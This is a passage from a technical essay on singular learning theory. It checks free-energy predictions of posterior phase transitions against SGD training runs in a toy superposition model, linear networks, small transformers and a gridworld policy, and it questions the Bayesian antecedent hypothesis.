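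They put little trust in the shares below n = 400. The posterior is more spread out, so more samples lie far from any critical point or near the border between two phases. High-loss variants of the 4-gon also begin to hold noticeable mass, and there may be others that nobody has catalogued. The free energy formula is also less reliable at small n, so agreement between theory and experiment in that range is only weak evidence for the theory.

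### How much the agreement shows

The experiment is good evidence that the posterior of a small neural network transitions from a simpler phase to a more accurate one. The predicted value of 601 is close to the observed range, but this is weaker evidence because the calculation omits terms that could each change the prediction by a similar amount.

Chen and colleagues take Δc from the prior density at the two critical points. A full calculation would include how steeply the loss rises around each point and how much prior probability lies in the 5-gon's free directions. For instance, the 5-gon's spare bias has to be negative, which excludes half of the prior. This factor alone lowers Δc by log 2, or about 0.69, and moves the prediction from 601 to about 562. The spare arrow also has to stay short, which lowers Δc further.

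Variation between training sets has the opposite effect. The formula uses the population loss, in which all six features are equally common. In a training set of 600 examples, each feature is active about 100 times on average, but the rarest of the six is active only about 87 times. The 5-gon comes in six versions, one for each feature it can omit, and the version without the rarest feature fits the training set unusually well. Each example lowers a version's log-odds against the 6-gon by 0.285 if its active feature is the omitted one, and raises them by 0.032 otherwise. Thirteen fewer examples of the omitted feature therefore raise this version's log-odds by about 4. It has only a sixth of the 5-gon's prior mass, which lowers them by 1.8. The net gain of more than 2 would delay the swap by over a hundred examples.

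### A factor of one half

The definition of the posterior is inconsistent with the losses in the table, and correcting this could roughly double the predicted sample size. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error, up to a constant. The losses in the table are averages of the full squared error. The free energy formula requires the negative log-likelihood, so under the stated density every loss difference should be half as large.

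With ΔL = −0.010275 and the other two numbers unchanged, the critical sample size is about 1,320. The factor also turns the posterior into a tempered one, in which n examples count as n/2, so the swap should come at twice 601, or about 1,202. The two estimates differ because rescaling n inside the logarithm changes Δc by 1.5 log 2, and a constant taken from the prior alone omits this change. Either prediction would be far above the observed range of 600 to 700.

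According to the description of the experiment, the sampler used the density with the factor, but the close match with 601 suggests that it used the full squared error. The text isn't enough to determine which is right, and the paper doesn't link to its code.

The observed swap can't show whether the factor should be included either, because Δc is uncertain. A swap between 600 and 700 requires a Δc between 2.7 and 4.6 without the factor, and between −3.4 and −2.6 with it. The prior contributes 2.75, which is within the first range. But the restrictions on the 5-gon's spare bias and arrow lower Δc, and Chen and colleagues do not calculate the steepness terms, so the second range remains possible.

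The speed of the transition would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on Δc. Between n = 600 and n = 700, the odds in favour of the 6-gon should grow by a factor of about 6.2 without the one half and about 2.2 with it. At n = 1,000, the formula without the one half gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times as much mass as the 5-gon, so only about two of 3,000 samples should be 5-gons. The map for one run at that size showed a distinct minor cluster of 5-gons and a few 5⁺-gons. That looks more like the slower transition, but a training set in which one feature happened to be rare could have the same effect. Reporting the shares for each training set, instead of averages over ten, would help distinguish these explanations.

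Much larger training sets would make the difference in speed easier to see, but the sampler fails on them. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the 5⁺ phase and rarely left it, and only one of them reached the 6-gon. Even with the factor of one half, the formula gives the 6-gon more than 10¹⁰ times as much mass as the 5⁺-gon. The measured shares at that size depended mostly on where the chains started.

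## What gradient descent does in the same toy model

Chen and colleagues also trained the 18-weight network with SGD on 1,000 examples. At that sample size, the 6-gon has most of the posterior mass, so the runs test whether training ends there too.

### Two groups of training runs

The first group used 30 random seeds. Each run started at a 4-gon, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the weights. It lasted 4,500 epochs (passes through the training set), or 225,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20 examples. Chen and colleagues chose this starting point so that runs would soon pass near high-loss critical points, which makes transitions easier to observe. Runs from an ordinary random start might behave differently.

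The experiment used 30 seeds, and an appendix plots every run that had a dynamical transition. It contains seven plots, and the main text shows one more run, which may also be one of the 30. So only seven or eight of the 30 runs moved from one plateau to another.

The second group had 400 runs, each starting from a random sample of the posterior at n = 100, where the posterior is still spread out and the starting points vary widely. These runs trained on 1,000 examples for 5,000 epochs. If SGD sampled the posterior, most of them would end in the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues plot the loss of all 400 runs over time but don't count how many ended in each phase, so we can't tell from the results whether a phase's share of runs matches its share of posterior mass.

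In both groups, the loss settled on plateaus at the values of known critical points. Some agreement is expected, because the gradient is small near any critical point and training slows down there. It is more informative that the 18 catalogued families were enough to label every plateau in the plotted runs. The main phases of the posterior also lie around critical points in the same catalogue.

### The observed transitions

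Chen and colleagues list eight transitions. As before, plus signs mark constant guesses and minus signs mark switched-off corners of the 4-gon.

| Transition | Features stored | Loss | λ | Ranks swap near n = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 2 → 3 | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
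| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 2 → 3 | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 3 → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 3 → 4 | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 4 → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 237 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 5 → 5 | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,590 |

The values of λ are exact for the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon and estimated for the 4-gons. The last column, calculated here from Chen and colleagues' losses, λ values and prior terms, gives the sample size at which the free energy formula assigns both phases equal mass. These sample sizes are rough. For the move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, Chen and colleagues use a λ difference of 2 rather than the table's 1.2, and obtain 380 instead of 237.

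The last labelled plateau is the 5-gon in four of the eight plotted runs, the 4-gon in two, the 4⁻-gon in one, and the 4⁻⁻-gon, which stores only two of the six features, in one. The transition from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon isn't labelled in any of the plots, so it presumably comes from the group of 400.

### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues estimated λ every 30 epochs along each plotted run. In the run shown in the main text, the network moved from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon. The loss fell in two steps while the estimated λ rose in two. They call this pattern "opposing staircases", and it also appears in the other plotted runs.

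They compare the pattern with the posterior, which also moves towards lower loss and higher complexity as the number of examples grows.

However, this pattern is almost unavoidable given the catalogue of critical points. In 151 of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 families, the family with the lower loss has the higher λ, based on exact values where they exist and estimates elsewhere. Any method that lowers the loss by moving between these families would therefore almost always raise λ. The staircases show that lower loss and higher complexity occur together in this landscape, but they aren't evidence that SGD responds to complexity.

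*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* reports growing evidence that gradient methods favor singular solutions. The pattern in Chen and colleagues' list also complicates that claim, because every transition goes to a phase with a higher λ, which is less singular. Gradient methods could still favor more singular solutions among those with similar loss, but these runs didn't test that, because the loss fell at every transition.

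### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues accept that transitions during training and transitions in the posterior don't have to accompany each other. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from phase A to phase B, B overtakes A in the posterior at some sample size.

They checked the eight transitions by plotting the free energy of each phase against n and looking for a crossing. They conclude that six have antecedents and that the evidence is inconclusive for the other two, from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻⁻ and from 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻. The estimated λ rises by only about 0.2 and 0.07 in these two transitions, while the standard deviations of the estimates are between 0.76 and 1.0. The calculated crossings are also at about 23 and 14 examples, which is too few for a large-n formula to be reliable.

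As a further check, the critical sample sizes should increase from one transition to the next if a run goes through several phases in the same order as the posterior. They do in the table, from 23 to 94 in one sequence, from 82 to 222 in another, and from 190 to 237 to 1,590 in the sequence that ends at the 5⁺-gon. The gap between 190 and 237 is well within the error of the λ estimates, so the order of those two is uncertain.

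A single training transition between two phases that never swap rank in the posterior would refute the hypothesis. Because training lowers the loss, the clearest counterexample would be a move to a phase that also has a lower λ and a smaller constant term, since the new phase would then rank above the old one at every sample size.

The toy model could hardly have produced a counterexample. With Chen and colleagues' numbers, the formula gives a crossing for all 153 pairs, because the family with the lower loss always has the larger prior term and nearly always the higher λ. Some of these crossings are at very small n and mean little. But any move that lowered the loss would have had an antecedent under the formula, so finding antecedents for the observed moves only weakly supports the hypothesis.

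Grokking, in which training moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one, would be a harder test. The generalising solution has a lower loss on fresh data and, in the network that Cullen and colleagues studied, a lower λ, so the posterior has no matching swap unless the constant terms favour memorisation. However, a memorising solution depends on the particular training set, so it is unclear whether it counts as the same phase when n changes.

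The hypothesis also places no condition on the run's own sample size. A run with 1,000 examples can make a move whose antecedent is at 1,590 examples, as in the last row of the table. During such a move, the posterior for the run's own data still favours the phase the run is leaving.

### The ranking at 1,000 examples

A stricter comparison uses the posterior at n = 1,000, the size of the training sets. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison for the training runs, but their tables include the necessary numbers. The free energy of each phase is approximately 1,000L + 6.91λ + c, where 6.91 is log 1,000 and c is the prior's contribution.

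| Phase | 1,000L | 6.91λ | c | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon | 104.2 | 39.8 | 2.0 | 146.0 |
| 5-gon | 68.7 | 48.4 | 3.6 | 120.7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 61.8 | 58.7 | 3.6 | 124.1 |
| 6-gon | 48.2 | 58.7 | 6.4 | 113.3 |

The move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon during training agrees with the free-energy ranking. The free energy falls by about 25, so the formula gives the 5-gon nearly 10¹¹ times as much mass as the 4⁺-gon. The λ of the 4⁺-gon is an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.5, but even with λ lowered by that much, the 5-gon has more than two million times as much mass.

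Training moves from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon even though this raises the free energy by 3.4, which corresponds to odds of about 31 to 1 in favour of the 5-gon. The 5⁺-gon has a slightly lower loss, but 1,000 examples are too few for this to outweigh its higher λ. SGD lowers only the loss, which does not include the λ log n term.

The formula favours the 6-gon over the 5-gon by about 1,700 to 1, yet Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that the move may be possible but unlikely at each step. They list no transitions to the 6-gon from any other phase either. Some of the 400 runs may have started close enough to the 6-gon to descend to it directly, which would not count as a transition.

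Sampling from the posterior supports this ranking without relying on the formula. At n = 1,000, the 6-gon had the largest share of samples, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon. The samples also help determine whether the definition of the posterior includes a factor of one half. With that factor, the formula would favour the 5-gon over the 5⁺-gon by several hundred to one, but it would also rank the 5-gon above the 6-gon, which contradicts the samples.

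The table uses the population loss, but SGD used one finite sample, which could change the odds for a particular run. For the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon, the difference in total training loss has a standard deviation of about 1.2 between sets of 1,000 examples, so reversing their order would take a training set almost three standard deviations from the average. For a 5-gon and the 6-gon, the standard deviation is about 5.5 and the average gap in free energy is 7.4, so the 5-gon that omits a given feature would outrank the 6-gon in roughly one training set in ten. If all the runs in a group shared one training set, as the description suggests, an unusual set would have affected all of them.

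One could also argue that 4,500 passes through the data should count as more than 1,000 examples. The 5⁺-gon outranks the 5-gon above about 1,590 examples, so a larger effective n would make the transition from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon consistent with the ranking. But a larger n can't explain runs that stop at the 5⁺-gon, because the 6-gon's lead over both phases also grows with n.

### Why the move to the 6-gon is missing

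The transition labels suggest an explanation that Chen and colleagues do not give. In every observed transition except the last, the network starts storing one feature for which it previously gave a constant guess. For example, the 4⁺-gon stores four features, gives a constant guess for a fifth and always outputs zero for the sixth. After the move to the 5-gon, the network also stores the fifth feature and still outputs zero for the sixth.

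A feature is dead if the network's output for it is zero on every input. None of the seven transitions up to the 5-gon changes the number of dead features. There are three in the sequence from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻, two in the sequence from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ to 4, and one in the sequence from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 5. Each sequence ends when no constant guesses remain and every feature is either stored or dead.

The ReLU units cause this. If the input to a feature's ReLU is below zero for every training example, the gradient for that feature's bias is exactly zero, so SGD can't change the bias. The feature's arrow can have a nonzero gradient only if it disturbs the outputs for other features, and that gradient pushes it away from their arrows.

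When a 5-gon's spare bias is well below zero, nothing in the training data would make the network start storing the sixth feature. Smaller batches or more training steps wouldn't help, because every example's gradient is zero along the 5-gon's three free directions. These same directions lower the 5-gon's λ and raise its posterior mass at small n.

The posterior sampler doesn't have this problem, because it adds random motion in every direction, including those where the loss is flat. This motion can carry the spare bias up to zero, where the loss starts to fall. In the run that Chen and colleagues show at n = 1,000, all six chains visited phases other than the 6-gon. The sampler was therefore moving between phases at a sample size where SGD did not get from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

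The observed move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is an exception, since it revives a dead feature. It could happen if the spare bias was only slightly below zero, or if the spare arrow was long enough to produce some output. Plotting the spare bias and arrow during one of these transitions would test this explanation.

A run that reaches the 5⁺-gon has no dead features left, but the 5⁺-gon is a local minimum, so every path from it to the 6-gon first raises the loss. Chen and colleagues calculated the second derivatives of the loss there and found that it rises in every direction except rotation. Batch noise could in principle carry a run over this barrier, but 5,000 epochs may be too few to see it happen.

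If this explanation is right, the final phase depends heavily on how many features are dead early in the run. Training can end in a phase with far less posterior mass than another. For the two plotted runs whose last plateau was the 4-gon, the formula gives the 6-gon more than 10¹⁵ times as much posterior mass as the 4-gon at n = 1,000. Chen and colleagues' starting point may have made dead features more common than a standard random start would.

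### A later set of runs

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 60 more toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps each and tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The hypothesis, based on an analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, is that the logarithm of this time depends linearly on the change in free energy.

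The result was inconclusive. Lakkapragada identified transitions as stretches in which the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease during training. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method but downwards with a simpler one. He also measured the difference in free energy between successive transitions, whereas the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states. He lists estimating that barrier as future work.

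Later papers describe the link between SGD and the posterior cautiously. Elliott and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' experiment as verifying the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but call its relation to stagewise learning in SGD conjectural. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior, but describes the theory as a useful guide to how structure develops in networks.

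Murfet was more positive, telling Filan that SGD in this toy model "does seem to do the thing that the Bayesian posterior wants to do", though he added that this is very unclear in general. His description fits the direction of the transitions, since SGD and the posterior both move between the same critical points towards lower loss and higher λ. It does not fit where training ended. The plotted runs stopped at phases with two to five stored features, while the posterior for 1,000 examples favoured the phase with six.

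## Why training gains complexity in steps

In the toy model of superposition, training lowered the loss and raised λ in steps, and the posterior shifts in the same way as the number of examples grows. This similarity doesn't by itself show that the posterior guides training, because gradient descent also learns in steps in linear networks, where we can solve the training equations exactly and no posterior appears in them.

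### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer. Its output is W₂W₁x, so a single matrix could compute the same function. But training proceeds differently with two matrices, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If both start small, learning begins very slowly.

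They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Training then depends on the data only through the correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly its two patterns are correlated. The rank of W₂W₁ is the number of modes the network has learned.

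For suitable starting weights, the modes develop independently. Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. Then

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. These equations describe gradient descent on (s − ab)²/2, so learning a mode completely lowers the loss by s²/2. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab obeys

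du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-curve. It grows exponentially while u is small and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final value at about

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 is half learned at t ≈ 1.9 and a mode of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.5. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final value. The loss drops from 2.5 to about 0.5 and then to zero, while the rank rises from zero to one to two.

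Smaller starting weights make the plateaus longer. With u₀ = 0.000001, the stronger mode is half learned at time 3.6 and the weaker one at 6.9. Between about 4.2 and 5.8, the stronger mode is more than 90% learned and the weaker one less than 10%, so the loss hardly changes.

Each plateau is near a saddle. When the network has learned only the stronger mode, learning the weaker one would lower the loss, but both weights for that mode are close to zero, so the gradient is too. Saxe and colleagues note that the only stable critical points of this loss are its global minima. Training therefore slows near one saddle, leaves it, and slows again near another. Later authors call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

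The equations assume that the starting weights line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random weights, using 32 input patterns whose outputs had a tree-like structure, and found that the S-curves still approximated learning well. They also found that a network with tanh units followed similar curves, but warned that this probably depends on the task.

### Steps in nonlinear networks

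Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to networks with ReLU units, convolutions or attention. They prove that any critical point of a narrow network is also a critical point of a wider one, for example when the extra units' weights are set to zero. The best solution for a one-unit network is therefore usually a saddle in a wider network.

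Certain relations between weights provably persist throughout training. For example, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. A run that leaves a saddle close to such a set of weights gains one effective unit and then slows near the next saddle. In experiments, six architectures learned tasks that need two units, and each first paused at a solution that one unit could express.

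What counts as an effective unit depends on the architecture. Linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks in their output, convolutional networks gain kernels, and attention models gain heads. Zhang and colleagues define simplicity by the number of effective units, without using λ.

The steps can have different causes. In linear networks they come from the data, because the strongest mode grows fastest in every unit. In networks whose units depend quadratically on their input weights, including a simplified form of attention, the steps come from differences between the units' starting weights. Each unit in these networks grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. If its size w follows dw/dt = w², a unit that starts at 0.010 becomes very large near t = 100, when a unit that started at 0.008 has only reached 0.04.

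These theorems show that paths between saddles exist. Zhang and colleagues use heuristic arguments and experiments to support the claim that training stays near these paths. They add that the same architectures can learn smoothly from other starting weights.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activation functions. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε, the plateau's length is proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2, as in Saxe's network, and to 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the plateau for r = 2 and makes it about a hundred times longer for r = 4.

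The theory does not always predict one mode per step. If the network has a single output and the target combines several features, all the features begin to grow together, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs, so the first escape produces one step instead of several. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments that have already shown deep ReLU networks going through several plateaus.

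### The posterior gives the same order

Under the free energy formula, a linear network also gains modes from strongest to weakest. We compare networks with just enough hidden units for each solution because, in a wider network, the solution with fewer modes is a saddle, where λ is undefined.

Suppose a 10 × 10 matrix maps ten inputs to ten outputs, each output has noise of variance 1, and there are two modes to learn, with strengths 0.2 and 0.1. A matrix of rank one has 19 free parameters and one of rank two has 36, so λ rises from 0 at rank zero to 9.5 at rank one and 18 at rank two. Learning the stronger mode lowers the loss by 0.02, and learning the weaker one lowers it by a further 0.005. With equal constants, the posterior starts to favor solutions that include the stronger mode at about 3,900 examples and solutions that include both at about 16,500.

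Learning a mode lowers the free energy by ns²/2 and raises it by Δλ log n, so the critical sample size scales roughly as 1/s². Spare hidden units would change Δλ but not this dependence on s. Statisticians call fitting such a network reduced-rank regression. *Dead Directions* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for this kind of calculation, since Aoyagi and Watanabe published a method for computing its learning coefficients in 2005.

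Gradient descent from u₀ = 0.001 learns the same two modes in the same order, at t ≈ 13 and t ≈ 23. The weaker mode needs about 4.2 times as many examples as the stronger one in the posterior, but only about 1.7 times as many steps in training. In the correspondence that Elliott and colleagues propose, every step uses a fixed number of fresh examples, so the two ratios would have to be equal. The correspondence therefore fails as a quantitative rule in the network we understand best.

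The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis nevertheless holds in this network. Each transition in training lowers the loss and raises λ, and the same two solutions swap rank in the posterior at some sample size. But the equations for a and b fully determine the transition, so the posterior plays no part in causing it. A matching swap in the posterior is therefore not evidence that the posterior explains a step in training.

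*Dead Directions* also finds that training provides less information than the theory uses. In a linear network with layers of 6, 8 and 4 units, moving the weights towards a low-rank solution in a controlled way gave an exponent of 0.253, close to the predicted 0.25. Along ordinary training runs, the same measurement recovered the rank but not the exponents.

### Experiments that could separate the two explanations

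Both explanations predict opposing staircases, so only an experiment that changes one proposed cause without changing the other can tell them apart. The table compares their predictions. The last column assumes that the number of examples seen so far plays the role of n.

| Change | Steps caused by saddles | Steps caused by the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Come later, with longer plateaus | Stay where they are |
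| One layer starts large, the other at zero | Almost disappear | Stay where they are |
| Fixed training set below a mode's critical size | Training learns the mode anyway | The mode never appears |
| Half the learning rate | Need twice as many training steps | Need the same number of training steps |
| Twice the batch size | Need the same number of training steps | Need half as many training steps |

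Changing the starting weights is the clearest test, because the posterior depends on the prior and the data but not on where a run begins. If a starts at 1 and b at 0 for both modes, the network still starts as the zero function and ends at the same solution. But the modes of strength 2 and 1 are now half learned at t ≈ 0.48 and t ≈ 0.60, so the loss falls with no plateau between them. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that the preference for low rank appears only when the starting weights are nearly balanced between layers.

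Fixing the size of the training set tests the final result as well as the timing. With 10,000 examples, the formula strongly favours the rank-one solution over the rank-two one for modes of strength 0.2 and 0.1. Gradient descent on those examples would still learn the weaker mode at about t = 20 and later fit noise. A network that permanently left out the weaker mode would be good evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

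Lowering the learning rate slows training, which the table takes into account, but it also reduces the random noise in the weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) suggests that noise from large steps can erase the influence of the starting weights, while training with very small steps may preserve it. A test of whether the starting weights matter should therefore use a small learning rate, because with a large one, a lack of effect could mean that noise had erased the difference.

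One can also change only the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) is about how optimisers differ in their bias towards simple solutions. Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all roughly equal, so every mode starts growing at the same speed. In the linear network with equal layers, the weaker mode would then finish first, because its weights need to grow less. The posterior would stay the same, because the data and the loss have not changed.

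The main experiments in the next three studies varied the random seed or the task instead. They show how widely the stepwise pattern occurs, and some of their details fit one explanation better than the other.

### Two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimated LLC of two transformers during training. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained to do linear regression. Each of its inputs contained several (x, y) pairs that followed the same random linear rule, and it had to predict the next y.

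The stage boundaries are the points where the smoothed curve of LLC estimates levelled off. This method finds stages in almost any curve that rises and falls, so the test is whether other measurements change at the same time, and in most stages they did.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows each token |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use position |
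| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Develops attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Develops heads that find and continue repeated sequences |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in its input |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Becomes less reliable on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Continues to lose reliability on large inputs |

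Each model also had a fifth stage in which the researchers found no notable change. Other random seeds gave similar divisions.

The estimated LLC sometimes fell during training, in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and in the regression model between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the latter period, many weights in the regression model's normalisation layers shrank to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

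Neither explanation of the staircase predicts this. Saddle-to-saddle theory describes networks that gain units, and in the usual Bayesian transition λ rises while the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they leave a full theoretical account as an open problem.

The regression model's performance on typical inputs kept improving while its LLC fell. If the weights before and after belong to two phases, the later phase has both lower loss and lower λ, so this kind of transition could refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. With a prior centred at zero, weights that shrink to zero would, if anything, favour the later phase more.

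It isn't a clean refutation, because Hoogland and colleagues did not sample the posterior at different values of n. They only estimated the LLC during training, mostly at weights that need not be minima, and reported stable estimates when a strong pull kept the samples near those weights. Theory gives little assurance that such sampling is accurate, since *From Global to Local* proves that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD do not apply even to deep linear networks.

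### From general regression to memorised tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied which of two solutions transformers learn. The researchers trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a linear function of x plus noise. The function's eight coefficients define the task. Each training set drew its tasks from a fixed list of M, with M between 1 and 32,768, or used a new random task for every sequence.

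A network can predict y with ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to the pairs seen so far and pulls them slightly towards zero. This works for any task. The network can instead memorise the list of M training tasks and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs. For any finite M, memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but it does poorly on tasks outside the list.

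Networks trained on few tasks went directly to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised to their training tasks, so their loss on new tasks fell at first and then rose. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended between ridge regression and the memorising solution. With 362 or more tasks, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there.

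Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. As the number of tasks M grows, the memorising solution's advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity λ should grow. With few tasks, the memorising solution has both lower loss and lower λ than ridge regression, so ridge regression never has the lower free energy. With more tasks, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so it has the lower free energy at first, until the memorising solution overtakes it. With very many tasks, the memorising solution would need more data than training provides to overtake ridge regression.

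Carroll and colleagues' measurements support most of this explanation. The loss gap shrank as M increased. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where ridge regression began to appear as a temporary stage. However, the estimate stopped rising above M = 32, while the list kept getting longer. They suggest that the networks may have learned the list incompletely.

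This study tests the formula better than a staircase in a single run does, because the formula has to predict how the path changes with M. But its main experiments did not sample the posterior, and they estimated the LLC only for fully trained networks. The LLC value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many tasks, not from the networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks at the time when they behaved like ridge regression.

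A difference in learning speed could produce the same order, with ridge regression appearing before memorisation. Every training sequence contributes to learning ridge regression, while each memorised task appears in only one sequence out of M. Increasing M therefore weakens the signal for each task and should delay memorisation, regardless of the posterior. Carroll and colleagues cite a model by Nguyen and Reddy for a related classification problem, in which the general solution develops faster than the memorising one.

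The networks trained on 362 or more tasks are a problem for the Bayesian explanation. The memorising solution has a slightly lower loss for every finite M, so these networks should eventually switch to it. Carroll and colleagues saw no sign of this and suggest four possible reasons: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference. With a loss gap of 0.0001 and a λ difference of 50, the switch would happen at about 8 million sequences, so ruling out too little training might require very long runs.

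### Three policies in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues looked for the same pattern in reinforcement learning, using the simulated mouse and cheese. Their version of the free energy formula replaces loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the current policy's average reward. The mouse moves on an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by a factor γ for each additional step. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could compute the regret exactly.

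In each episode, the cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and anywhere on the grid with probability α. According to the caption for the main run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes, but the stated α = 0.6 implies about 40%. The policy was a 15-layer convolutional network trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them.

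Elliott and colleagues found three main phases:

- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it takes a shortest route to the corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
- In phase 3, it goes directly to the cheese.

In 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mean LLC estimate rose from 28 to 126 to 329 (standard deviations 6, 47 and 85), and regret dropped sharply at each transition. Stopping the example run after about 2,000 updates would have produced a mouse that heads for the corner, even though the cheese was elsewhere in most episodes.

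During phase 3, the LLC estimates gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler weights for nearly the same behaviour. Complexity also fell in the regression transformer, and an account based only on upward steps leaves out both falls.

The researchers estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training but did not sample the posterior at different numbers of episodes. We can still check the formula's ranking by calculating the regret of idealised versions of the three policies. If no episode runs out of time, the regrets are about 0.51, 0.37 and 0 for phases 1, 2 and 3. Moving from phase 1 to phase 2 therefore reduces the regret by 0.14 and raises the LLC by 98, a reduction of 0.0014 per unit of LLC. Moving from phase 2 to phase 3 reduces the regret by 0.37 and raises the LLC by 203, a reduction of 0.0018 per unit.

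Under Chen and colleagues' rule, each transition in a Bayesian sequence must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. These numbers don't fit the rule, so with equal constants phase 2 would never have the most posterior mass. The posterior would go directly from phase 1 to phase 3, yet the training runs stayed in phase 2 for a long time. A saddle could cause this delay, because training can slow down near a saddle regardless of its rank in the posterior.

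The margin is small. If the mean LLC of phase 2 were 109 instead of 126, phase 2 would have the lowest free energy for some range of n, and the constant terms could have a similar effect. The calculation compares only ratios, so it doesn't depend on how many episodes count as one example.

Elliott and colleagues also trained 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 combinations of α and γ. At γ = 0.99, the runs with α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped phase 2, as did some runs with α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98. The formula gets the direction of this effect right, because it makes phase 2 less competitive as α rises. At γ = 0.98, the reduction in regret from phase 2 to phase 3 is 2.2 times the reduction from phase 1 to phase 2 when α = 0.4, and 2.9 times when α = 0.7. But the saddle explanation predicts the same direction, since a higher α means more episodes with the cheese away from the corner, and these strengthen the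 gradient towards going directly to the cheese.

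## Whether minibatch noise makes training a posterior sampler

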